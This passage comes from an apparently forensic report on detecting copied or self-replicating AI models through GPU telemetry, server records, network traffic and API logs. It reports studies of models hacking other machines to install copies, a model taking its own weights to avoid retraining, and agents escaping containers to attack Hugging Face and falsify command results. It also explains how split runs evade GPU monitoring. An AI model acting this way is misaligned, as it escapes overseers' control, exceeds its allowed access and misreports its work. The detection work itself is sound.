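The measured times roughly match the sum. Moving each layer's experts to the CPU added about 0.4 milliseconds per token with CUDA and about 0.6 with Vulkan. With half the layers' experts on the CPU, the model still generated 51 tokens per second, more than three times the 15.6 that lu_zero measured on a 128-core server without a GPU, using a larger 5-bit file of the same model.

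GPU memory use doesn't directly show how much of a model is on the card, and a split run of a fairly small model can nearly fill a consumer card. With Vulkan, the card stayed almost full until the experts of 12 layers had moved off it, because llama.cpp used the freed space for a longer context. With the experts of 20 layers moved, the model still used 16,944 mebibytes of GPU memory, equal to 85% of the model file's size, plus 10,075 mebibytes of main memory.

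### Streaming the weights through the GPU

With streaming, the GPU does all the computing. Weights that don't fit in the GPU's memory stay in main memory, and the engine copies each layer to the GPU when it's needed, then reuses the space for the next one.

Streaming a model this way is slow for a single conversation. Sugiura and colleagues used Hugging Face Accelerate, a widely used software library, to stream a model of more than 60 gibibytes through an RTX 5090, which has 32 gibibytes of memory. Copying took about 98% of the generation time, leaving the GPU at most 2% for computing. Average power was 219 watts, compared with 193 watts when the CPU did all the computing.

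Streaming weights to the GPU is slow even over a faster link. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026) tested two large models on NVIDIA's GH200, which connects a CPU and a data-centre GPU much more closely than an ordinary computer does. The models generated tokens at 4–22% of the speed expected from models that fit on the GPU, and each token took 1.8 to 7.2 times as much energy. A copy that streams its weights for every token therefore has to run much longer and use more GPU energy to produce the same text, which makes it easier to detect in a record of long-term use.

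Streaming works far better for reading a prompt than for writing an answer, because hundreds or thousands of tokens can use the weights each time they are copied to the GPU. *A 35B Hybrid-Attention Mixture-of-Experts Model on a 6GB 2011 GPU* (2026) describes a setup in which the GPU reads the prompt while the experts stream through its memory, and the CPU then writes the answer alone. An agent running this way would use the GPU only in bursts, when it received new text.

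### The OSDI 2026 system

*Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design*, presented at the OSDI systems conference in July 2026, combines streaming with expert offloading. The test machine has two AMD EPYC 9355 processors, 1.15 terabytes of main memory with a theoretical bandwidth of 1,228 gigabytes per second, and two RTX 5090 cards with 32 gigabytes each. The main test model is DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and runs at its original precision of 8 bits per weight.

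To read a long prompt, the system streams the model through the GPU in three parallel processes. One loads weights, one computes with them, and one frees the space. The experts pass through a buffer that normally holds one layer's worth, between 11.3 and 16.9 gigabytes depending on the model. At 11.3 gigabytes for each of 58 layers, about 655 gigabytes of weights pass through the card for one prompt, though the card never holds more than a small part of them at once. The system reads up to 1,200 tokens per second with one GPU and more than 1,800 with two. For prompts longer than roughly 50,000 tokens, computing takes longer than copying, so the GPU should be busy almost all the time.

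Streaming the whole model isn't worth the delay for prompts of up to about 4,000 tokens, and in the response-time tests the CPU processed those prompts instead.

When the model generates text, the experts stay in main memory. For each layer, the GPU spends about 350 microseconds on attention, then the CPU spends about 450 microseconds on the experts. The total for 61 layers is about 49 milliseconds per token, which is consistent with the measured speed of 21.5 tokens per second. With 4-bit weights, the model generated 28 tokens per second. The GPU is active for about 44% of each layer's time, far more than in the 40-gigabyte example, because the CPU reads only a few experts and this server has very fast memory. If two conversations run together, the GPU can work on one while the CPU works on the other, which raises GPU use further.

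At these speeds, the agent task from the CPU-only comparison, with 200,000 tokens to read and 100,000 to write, would take about 80 minutes, compared with at least 4.4 hours for Kimi-K2.5 on a single processor. This estimate is optimistic because an agent usually receives its text in short pieces that don't benefit from streaming. But writing takes up nearly all of that time, so a split copy of a very large open model could do useful work on a server with two consumer cards.

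### How a split run looks in GPU telemetry

A program that splits a model still uses the GPU, so it appears in the driver's process list and takes up GPU memory. However, a monitoring rule that reports only allocations as large as the suspect model misses a 40-gigabyte model that holds 10 gigabytes on the card. On the OSDI machine, such a rule could never report the 671-gigabyte model, because the two cards together have only 64 gigabytes. The absence of an alert therefore doesn't mean that the GPU record is empty, and the investigator needs to see the readings themselves.

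The readings from all cards also need to be added up. *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes splitting open models of 284 to 753 billion parameters between main memory and several GPUs. In a setup like this, the GPUs together hold only a small share of the model, and each card holds only a fraction of that share.

Utilisation can be misread too. In the 40-gigabyte example, the GPU works for 10 milliseconds out of every 385. A reading that covers a full second would be about 2% or 3%, and one that covers only a sixth of a second would be zero more than half the time. Someone who saw a few such readings could easily think the card was idle. Processing a long prompt keeps the GPU much busier. The OSDI system takes just under 30 seconds to read 32,000 tokens on one GPU, so a monitor that collects data every 30 seconds would probably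 record the burst once, as high utilisation with much less memory in use than the model needs.

A program that uses only ten gigabytes of GPU memory could be running a split model, but it could also be a game, a video editor or a small model that fits entirely on the card. A small model would keep the GPU busy nearly all the time while generating text, whereas the dense model in the example would use it less than 3% of the time. The program running the dense model would also hold about 30 gigabytes of main memory and keep the CPU busy. Comparing each program's use of GPU and main memory is therefore more informative than applying a fixed limit to GPU memory alone.

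A complete GPU record with no unexplained program is strong evidence against a split run on that machine, because the program would have had to keep some weights, or at least a buffer for them, on the card while it used the GPU.

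## Running a copy on rented servers, compromised hosts and small devices

A copied model can run entirely on a GPU and still be missing from an investigator's records if the GPU belongs to somebody else. The copy may run on a server rented from a cloud provider, a server it has broken into, or a group of cheap household devices that share one model. The customer controls most of the GPU readings on a rented server. Readings from a compromised server belong to its owner, who may not collect any, and hardly anyone collects them from household devices.

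A copy that leaves no GPU records still needs a machine to run on, and its weights have to be transferred to that machine. An investigator can therefore look for accounts, payments and network traffic.

### Rented servers

Cloud providers usually rent out GPUs as part of a virtual machine. Customers often install the GPU driver themselves, as on Google Cloud, so they also decide whether to keep a GPU history. If a copy runs on such a machine, the copy or whoever rented the machine for it makes that decision. An innocent customer who kept the default settings may also have no GPU history. Logs stored only on the virtual machine's disk are lost when the customer deletes that disk.

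The provider has other records. To bill for a machine, it has to know which account rented it, what type it was, and when it started and stopped. It normally also has payment details and the network addresses the customer logged in from, and some providers check the customer's identity. These records can show that an account had a GPU at a certain time, but not which program ran on it. They are most useful when combined with other evidence, such as a large transfer to the address of a GPU server that an unknown account had rented an hour earlier.

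A long run also costs money. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the safety organisation Palisade Research, puts the rent of one A100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, at $1 to $2 per hour. An A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory can run a model with 27 billion parameters, and renting one for four weeks (672 hours) would cost $672 to $1,344. Two of the newer H100 GPUs, which the researchers used for a model with 122 billion parameters, cost $5 to $8 per hour, or $3,360 to $5,376 for four weeks.

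The person who started the copy may not be the one who pays that bill. If a copy uses stolen login details for a company's cloud account, the charge appears on that company's invoice. An organisation that suspects one of its own models should therefore check its cloud bills for GPU machines that none of its teams can explain. An identity check can also mislead, because the documents may belong to somebody who knows nothing about the account.

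Provider records are hard to use if the investigator doesn't know which provider to ask. There are many providers, in many countries, and they generally don't show customer records to outsiders without a legal order. If one provider reports that it found nothing, that report covers only its own machines.

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested some of the skills an AI agent would need to rent a server without help. Their benchmark, RepliBench, has 86 tasks that cover obtaining resources, taking weights out of the systems that hold them, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it there for a long time. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute, models consistently did well at obtaining computing power, including navigating providers' interfaces, but struggled to install copies and to keep access to the machines.

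Air and colleagues report that the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. This measure is generous, since a real agent may not get ten attempts at each step. The institute also warned that a model that succeeded on every separate task might still be unable to replicate from start to finish.

Air and colleagues cite a later report by the institute, from December 2025, in which measured self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. An investigator can therefore no longer dismiss a claim about a rented server by arguing that agents can't handle the steps. But the institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, so these results give no reason to think that models often try.

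### Compromised servers

The Palisade experiment of May 2026 tested whether an agent could break into another machine and set up a working copy there. Earlier studies had either given the agent access to the second machine or tested hacking without replication.

In most runs, the researchers set up two isolated software environments on one GPU server. One contained the agent, and the other a web application with a security weakness. In a single prompt, the researchers told the agent to get into the second environment and install a full copy of the model and its harness, and the agent then worked without human help. The open-weight models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models run only on their developers' servers and can't reach their own weights, so the researchers gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to copy instead.

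A run counted as a success if the replica answered inference requests, which is the fourth of the six stages of a replication claim. The replica didn't have to do anything else or stay up for any length of time. The table shows how far the runs got.

| Model that did the copying | All runs | Refusals | Weights copied | Server started | Replica answered | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
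| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 35 | 34 | 29 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 32 | 26 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | – | – | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 27 | 16 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 13% |

GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and the older Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never produced a working replica. The success rates leave out refusals. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B both succeeded in 33% of the runs they didn't refuse, but in 15% and 27% of all runs, respectively. The samples are also small. Qwen3.6-27B's 33% comes from 16 successes in 48 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 47%.

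Opus 4.6 achieved its high rate by installing a different model. The result doesn't show that Opus 4.6 can copy itself, because that would require access to its own weights and machines large enough to run them.

Many runs ended with the weights on the second machine but no working model. Opus 4.5 copied the weights in 32 runs and got an answer in only 6. In 6 of the other 26 runs it never started the model server, and in 20 it started the server but got no answer. Qwen3.6-27B copied its weights in 27 runs and started a server in 16 of them. Finding a model's files on a compromised server is therefore weak evidence that the model ran there. In the runs where no server started, even perfect GPU telemetry from the second machine would have shown nothing.

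Anyone with a GPU server's telemetry could easily see a successful replica running on it. At 16 bits per weight, Qwen3.6-27B takes up 54 of an A100's 80 gigabytes of memory. Air and colleagues list unusual GPU use and new model-server processes among the signs of a replicating agent. But they add that model servers are routine in organisations that work with AI, so the owner may have the evidence and not recognise it. An investigator with a suspect server's address should ask its owner for the GPU history before the monitoring system deletes it.

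#### The chain over four machines

The researchers also ran one test on four virtual machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, rented from three providers. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine with one prompt. The agent copied its weights and harness to the American machine, started the model there and passed on the prompt. The new copy did the same with the next machine. The researchers stopped the test when the model was running on the fourth machine, after 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy.

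All four copies used data-centre GPUs in the ordinary way. Someone with complete telemetry from the Canadian machine would have seen the original model running but no sign of the other three copies.

This chain shows that repeated copying is possible, but one run can't show how often it works. In the isolated environments, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 10 of 114 attempts at the second step and in 6 of 94 at the third, without refusals. If Qwen3.6-27B succeeded a third of the time at each step, and the steps were independent, it would complete three steps in a row about once in 27 tries.

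#### What the experiment leaves open

The target machines were much easier to break into than most real ones. The researchers had put one simple weakness in each, and none had the firewalls or intrusion detection that a company might use. The prompt also named the machine to attack. Air and colleagues think that finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they didn't test whether a model could do this. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared the test environments to "soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He expects far less alarming results in a company network with even a medium level of monitoring.

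The agents also had instructions to replicate, so the results don't show whether a model would do so without being told to. Some evidence comes from an experiment cited by Air and colleagues, in which researchers first trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Since such attempts seem to depend on particular circumstances, an investigator should look for whatever could have prompted one. An instruction to replicate in the agent's prompt would make the claim much more plausible.

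A compromised machine can use a model held on another machine. In a computer worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine) described on the research site CleverHans, machines with little computing power send prompts to a model on compromised GPU servers.

### One model spread over many small devices

A model that is too large for any one device can run on several together. The usual method, pipeline splitting, extends the division of layers between a GPU and a CPU to separate machines:

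1. Each device stores a few consecutive layers of the model.
2. The first device runs the text through its layers and sends the intermediate result to the second.
3. Every other device does the same with its own layers and passes the result on.
4. The last device produces the next token and sends it back to the first, and the cycle starts again.

While the model runs, the devices send only intermediate results over the network. Adding devices adds memory but doesn't speed up a single conversation, because each device has to wait for the one before it.

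Zhou and Freeman (2026), of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, examined whether a replicating model could run on such devices. They published the study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, on 12 October 2026. In one test, the team ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 26 billion parameters, on 15 off-brand Android TV boxes. The boxes cost about $55 each and together generated 0.39 tokens per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. Each box held two of the model's layers, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026).

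Each box needs just over 1 gigabyte of memory to hold its share of the model, and the boxes in the test had 4 gigabytes each. The whole model takes up about 16 gigabytes at 0.6 bytes per parameter, which is typical of a 4-bit file.

At 0.39 tokens per second, the group can write about 34,000 tokens per day. Writing the 100,000 tokens in the agent task from the CPU comparison would alone take about three days. Kimi-K2.5, a model forty times as large, wrote the same amount in less than a fifth of that time on a single server processor, even at its slowest measured speed. But the group is fast enough for a program that sends a few messages a day or slowly looks for other devices.

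The boxes in the test shared a local network, where messages arrive almost at once. Tom's Hardware notes that this made the test considerably faster. Each token took about 2.6 seconds. If the boxes were in different homes and each of the 15 handovers took 50 milliseconds longer, a token would take about 3.3 seconds, and the daily total would fall to about 26,000 tokens.

#### Which models completed the replication test

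The team tested replication separately from the TV boxes. It used eight Google Cloud machines that imitated Android devices, according to Tom's Hardware. The model GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the other. None of the other open-weight models in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. Zhou and Freeman say that models stronger than GLM-5.2 can also complete the sequence.

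However, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and gave instructions from there, because it has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte. It installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each device instead of a copy of itself. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that the researchers call the result an upper bound on real-world success because the devices accepted connections without authentication. If a real case worked like this test, the investigator would have two different models to find, and the one doing the planning would probably be on a GPU server.

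Smaller models managed only parts of the process. Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion parameters, got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware. Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters can complete many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. So far, the only open model able to replicate from start to finish is far too large to fit on cheap devices.

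Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The forecast uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Tom's Hardware. That index combines many benchmark results into one score of general ability, so a small model could reach the required score and still fail at replication. Real devices may also have protections that the test left out. The forecast is a reason to take claims about small devices more seriously in 2027, but it is not evidence that a copy was running on them in 2026.

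#### How fast such a copy could spread

Even a small model with the necessary ability would spread slowly. The team estimated that, at the speeds measured on the TV boxes, setting up inference on a new device would take 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma4-26B-A4B, Tom's Hardware reports. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to take days to double.

If the number of groups doubled every four days, one group of 15 boxes would become 128 groups, or 1,920 boxes, after four weeks. A claim that a model running only on such boxes had spread to thousands of them overnight would be very hard to believe. Ordinary malware with a fixed program can spread that fast, and so could a copy that used such malware to enter the devices and used the model only for unfamiliar problems.

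Even a very large network of infected devices would have little computing power. At its peak, the Kimwolf network had more than two million infected devices, mostly Android TV boxes. The Anthropic team calculated that a network of that size could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B-A4B, but with a combined inference capacity equal to only about 40 H100 GPUs.

No standard GPU record would show any of this, because off-brand TV boxes don't contain NVIDIA cards and their owners are unlikely to install other monitoring tools. Some newer devices, such as security cameras and video-conferencing systems, have chips made for running small AI models. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes these devices as prime targets for such a worm. The lack of GPU records from a household device is therefore almost no evidence of whether it helped run a model.

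### Moving the weights

The time needed to move a model depends on the size of its files and the speed of the connection:

seconds = gigabytes × 8 ÷ gigabits per second

The factor of 8 converts bytes to bits. A model with 27 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 54 gigabytes, or 432 gigabits. At 1 gigabit per second, the transfer takes 432 seconds, or about 7 minutes. The table gives the time for other models and connections.

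| Model and format | Size | 10 Gbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 20 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit | 4.9 GB | 4 seconds | 39 seconds | 7 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B, 4-bit (estimated size) | 16 GB | 13 seconds | 2 minutes | 21 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 16-bit | 54 GB | 43 seconds | 7 minutes | 72 minutes | 6 hours |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, Palisade's files | 119 GB | 95 seconds | 16 minutes | 2.6 hours | 13 hours |
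| Kimi-K2.5, 4-bit | 621 GB | 8 minutes | 83 minutes | 14 hours | 69 hours |

These are minimum times, since real connections rarely sustain their full speed. Even a very large model can move between data centres in an afternoon. Uploading it over a home connection at 20 megabits per second takes days, and the household would probably notice.

An investigator can also use the formula to check a claim. In the Palisade chain, each copy took about 54 minutes. If the model's files took up 54 gigabytes, the connections must have averaged at least 133 megabits per second, a speed data centres easily reach. Copying the same files out of an office in ten minutes would take at least 720 megabits per second, so an investigator who hears that claim can check the office's internet contract to see whether its connection was fast enough.

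#### Would anyone notice the transfer?

O'Reilly told The Guardian that a replicating model would have to send 100 gigabytes through a company network for every new host, which would be so noticeable that a skilled attacker would avoid it. Air and colleagues agree that large transfers are one sign of replication, but note that their agents used different transfer methods from run to run, so a rule written to detect one method would miss others. They add that people in organisations that work with AI move model files of this size all the time.

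The argument from size is weaker still if the model is public. In a minority of the successful Palisade runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for AI models, instead of copying them from the first machine. Nobody had suggested this, and the researchers saw it most often with Opus 4.6. In these runs, only the harness and the prompt had to come from the first machine, so nothing large left it. Zhou and Freeman also expect that a worm could download its weights again from a public site.

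Downloading an open model still leaves records on the new host's network. The host receives as much data as it would from a direct copy, so O'Reilly's argument applies there, even though the original machine's network looks normal. The website may also have a record of the download. Investigators should therefore look for large incoming downloads on the suspected hosts and not rely on outgoing traffic from the original machine.

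For a closed model, outgoing traffic is much better evidence. There is no public copy to download, so the weights have to leave the developer's systems at least once. The essay *personality self replicators* notes that current models' large files make it difficult to copy the weights out, and that some commercial labs have started to introduce safeguards against it. If a developer has complete records of outgoing traffic and finds no transfer large enough to contain the weights, that is strong evidence that the model did not copy itself out over the network. It doesn't rule out a copy that somebody carried out on a disk or made from an earlier leak.

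The developer has to look for transfers smaller than the original model, because the copy may have been quantised. Quantising a 54-gigabyte, 16-bit model to 4 bits shrinks it to about 16 gigabytes, so a search that ignores everything below 50 gigabytes would miss it. A transfer can also be slow or split into parts, so the total sent to each destination over several weeks is more useful than the peak speed.

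Many networks already record the necessary figures in flow records, which list which addresses exchanged data, when, and how much, but not the contents. They still give the size of a transfer when the data is encrypted. An investigator could learn from them that 54 gigabytes went to a rented server in another country, but not whether the data was a model, a backup or a collection of videos.

A company may delete these records before it detects an intrusion. A replication in the Palisade tests took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant that Air and colleagues cite. If a company deletes its flow records after a week, the first day's records will be gone before it detects the intrusion in at least half of such cases.

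#### Traffic between small devices

A model split over household devices produces traffic when the weights arrive and while the model runs. Tom's Hardware expects the combined traffic to be very easy to detect. That seems right for the arrival of the weights, at least if somebody is watching, because a TV box would have to receive about a gigabyte of them, often along with other software.

The running model may produce little traffic. The intermediate result for a token is typically a few thousand numbers. With 3,000 numbers of two bytes each, every box would send 6 kilobytes per token, or about 200 megabytes per day at 0.39 tokens per second. It would also send 6 kilobytes for each token the model reads. A household that streams films wouldn't notice this amount. The pattern is more unusual, because a TV box normally exchanges data with a few companies' servers and has no reason to send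 small messages to TV boxes in other homes all day.

Households rarely keep network records, so the internet provider is the most likely source of this evidence. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* reports the researchers' view that providers can spot the unusual traffic and cut infected homes off from the rest of the network. Providers did this against Mirai, an earlier network of infected household devices. Quarantine cleared 92% of infections within 14 days, compared with 74% when customers received no notice. But Mirai was conventional malware that security researchers knew how to recognise, whereas a provider would first have to learn what a split model's traffic looks like.

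## Calling a model through a remote API

An agent can work on a machine that holds no model. Its harness sends text over the network to a server, which runs the model on that text and sends back the answer. These requests go through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests and answers. The weights stay on the server, so the agent's machine needs no GPU. An investigator should therefore expect an empty GPU record there, whether or not the agent ran.

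### What runs where

One step of the agent's work goes like this:

1. The harness puts together a request from the agent's instructions, its task and the history of what it has done so far.
2. It sends the request to the server with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account that pays.
3. The server runs the model and returns an answer, which may contain a command.
4. The harness carries out the command on the local machine, saves the result and starts again.

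The local machine only handles text and runs commands, so the cheapest rented server is usually enough. The agent is also easy to move. If its harness, instructions and memory take up 5 megabytes, copying them over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes 0.04 seconds, compared with about 7 minutes for the 54 gigabytes of Qwen3.6-27B, so a search for large transfers won't find the copy.

A harness that seems to use a remote model may be calling a server program on the same computer, because many local engines, including llama.cpp, accept requests in the same format as commercial services. An investigator should check the address the harness sends its requests to before setting aside the local GPU and CPU records.

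### Copied weights, a copied agent or a different model

People who say that an AI "copied itself" may mean that its weights moved, that the agent moved but still calls the original model, or that the agent installed a different model to continue its work. Each claim needs different evidence.

To show that the weights moved, an investigator needs to find them on the second machine or a record of a transfer large enough to contain them. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, can show that two files are identical. Quantising a copy rounds its weights and so changes its hash, but the developer can still compare its tensor shapes with the original's and check whether the weights match apart from the rounding. Even a perfect match proves only the first of the six stages of a replication claim.

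If the agent was copied but the model was not, both machines should contain matching harness files, instructions and memory, and the second machine should have sent requests to the original model. Requests from both machines during the same hours are the best evidence of a second working agent. If requests stop coming from one address and start coming from another, somebody may have moved the agent without duplicating it. A copied agent can run without the first one, but it still needs the provider, which can stop it by blocking its API key.

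If a different model took over, the agent's files match the original's but the weights don't. This happened in Palisade's tests when Claude and GPT models installed Qwen weights on the target machine. The new model has to run somewhere, so GPU records are relevant again, but the investigator has to look for a model of a different size.

If the agent is still running, an investigator can test whether its model is local or remote by disconnecting the machine from the network. If the agent still gets answers from the model, the model is on that machine. If it doesn't, the model was probably elsewhere, although the agent may also have stopped because its task needed the network.

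### Moving a persona through a fine-tuning service

An agent's character can also move to other weights. In one experiment, researchers tested whether a persona from Reddit that describes itself as an "awakened" AI could direct its own transfer. They first fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on examples) until it readily adopted the persona. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 then asked the persona what a successor should preserve and helped it produce 50 example conversations. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4o on only these conversations.

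The researchers asked each model to rate seven descriptions of its identity from −2 to +2, without giving it the persona's instructions. The score is the persona's rating minus the average rating of the other six descriptions. The original GPT-4o scored −1.08, the model they had trained scored +0.88, and its successor scored +1.38. Each score comes from only four trials. The same conversations raised the score of Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with a different architecture, only from +0.25 to +0.42.

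In another test, the persona saw 50 pairs of answers and had to pick its own answer from each. The persona picked correctly 58% of the time when its successor had the persona's written instructions, which is not clearly better than guessing, and 98% of the time when the successor didn't have them. The persona also mistook answers from the untrained GPT-4o with the same instructions for its own in 39 of 50 pairs. Much of the resemblance therefore came from the instructions, which anyone can copy as a short text file. The researchers had rewritten the judging instructions after an earlier version favoured exaggerated answers.

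A transfer like this can happen without leaving a GPU record on the customer's machine. The customer uploads example conversations, and the provider trains and stores the new weights on its own servers. The 50 conversations contained 600 messages, so at 300 tokens per message they would be less than a megabyte. The provider would have the training file, a record of the training job and a new model in the customer's account. These records can show that somebody trained a model to imitate the persona, but they are not evidence that the original weights left the provider.

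### A worm that shares a few GPUs

The remote model doesn't have to belong to a commercial provider. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a worm, featured on the CleverHans site, that runs its model on infected machines instead. The team, led from the University of Toronto, built it in 2026 around an open-weight model that fits on one A100. Every infected machine runs its own agent, and those with a suitable GPU also run the model for the others. If a GPU machine is overloaded or offline, requests go to another.

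The researchers released the worm 15 times in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. It reached an average of 20.4 machines in runs of up to seven days. Only 306 of 954 attempts produced a working copy of the agent, but the worm could try the same machine again from several others. The network was also easy to attack because every machine had at least one known type of weakness, no active defences were running, and every machine could connect to every other.

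Those 15 runs tested how agents spread more than how models spread. To save hardware, the researchers used a shared pool of GPUs to answer all the requests, so the worm didn't have to set up the model on the machines it infected. They tested that step separately, and the worm installed a working model server and agent in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%).

Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with a GPU. In a real infection of such a network, the other 28 would have no GPU records, while the few that ran the model could be very busy because each target took hundreds of model calls. An investigator who examined one infected machine at random would probably find an agent but no model. Even empty GPU records on all five machines wouldn't rule out the worm, because it could send its first requests to GPU machines infected earlier in another network.

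The detection ideas in Guan and colleagues' countermeasures section don't depend on GPU records. Their worm sent regular messages to its controllers over unusual network ports, added its own login keys to the machines it entered, and tried the same stolen passwords on many machines. It also took about five days to reach half the network, which gives defenders time to react. But the researchers deliberately gave it no way to hide, and they warn that a later worm might not leave these signs.

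They also checked each machine directly for a running agent rather than relying on the worm's logs alone, because the agent could change its code and had done so several times. They counted a copy only if the logs and the checks agreed. An investigator should likewise check a suspect agent's logs against the machines themselves.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The agents acted on outside machines while the models ran at OpenAI.

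According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must exploit software weaknesses. The agents worked in containers, isolated software environments inside OpenAI's research infrastructure, and had no direct internet access. They got out through a weakness in Artifactory, the server that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets at Hugging Face. The main model was an internal research prototype, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

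*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI testing organisation METR, describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Neither review describes a copy of the models running at Hugging Face. The agents controlled some of the workers through a small script, which fetched commands every five seconds from a dataset on Hugging Face's site and put the results there. Perfect GPU telemetry from those workers would not have revealed a language model. Their connection records need not have contained any calls to an AI provider either, because the requests to the model took place inside OpenAI. An agent can act on a machine that runs neither its harness nor its model.

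#### Whether any weights moved

OpenAI's report lists what the agents took from Hugging Face and its users, including passwords and other credentials, four private code repositories, and private data such as a 731-megabyte file. It doesn't mention any transfer of OpenAI's weights to an outside machine, but it doesn't state outright that there was none. METR can't settle the question because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security breach.

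The agents gained wide access to OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents took control of a group of OpenAI's servers and read 956 entries in a store of passwords and keys. Given this access, an explicit finding about the weights would have been useful. But METR found that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how ExploitGym scored its answers, which gives no particular reason to expect the agents to copy themselves.

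OpenAI kept control of the models. By 23 July, it had shut down the known workloads of the internal model's family and locked down the weights. It stopped all inference with the internal model on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) also announced that it had encrypted the internal model and restricted researchers' access to it. These steps fit the rest of the published evidence, though they don't show that the weights had never left. Most likely, OpenAI's servers ran the models throughout and no weights moved.

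#### How the two companies made the connection

The Indian Express reports that Hugging Face analysed a log of more than 17,000 actions. Even with this evidence, the company said in its first disclosure on 16 July that it did not know which model the attacker's agents used, or even whether the model was hosted. Programmer Simon Willison quotes the disclosure on his blog.

Comparing records gave the answer. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because an intruder had taken them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

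OpenAI, the provider, had the decisive records but didn't recognise what they meant until a week after the attack ended. Its security tools had raised an alert about related activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. A provider's failure to report a problem is therefore weak evidence that its model was not involved, unless somebody has asked the provider to search for specific keys, addresses or times.

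METR found that in at least 96 of the agent transcripts it examined, about 7%, an agent had falsified the result of a command or replaced the command it appeared to run. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both may be true if the logs correctly recorded the output of tools that agents had tampered with. A provider's log is strong evidence of what the model received and wrote, but to confirm what a command did, an investigator needs records from the machine that ran it.

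### The records that API calls leave

When an agent calls a commercial API, several parties can hold evidence:

| Evidence | Who may hold it | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | The agent's machine, the account's owner, the provider | Which account the agent used | A stolen key leads to its victim |
| Request log | The provider | Model, time, sender's address, number of tokens, sometimes the text | The provider may delete it, often the text first |
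| Bill | The account's owner, the provider | How much the account used each model | Often gives only totals |
| Name lookup | The operator of the name server | Which service the machine looked up | Doesn't prove that a request followed |
| Connection record | The local network, the internet or cloud provider, the API provider | Addresses, times and amounts of data | May lead only to a relay |
| Request timing | Anyone with detailed connection records, the API provider | The rhythm of the agent's work | Other automatic programs can look similar |

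#### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption normally hides the API key, prompt, answer and model name from the local network, but the network's flow records still contain the addresses, times and amounts of data. The server's name is usually visible too, because the machine sends it unencrypted when it opens the connection, although a newer standard encrypts it. Some companies decrypt their employees' traffic at a central checkpoint, and their logs may contain whole requests.

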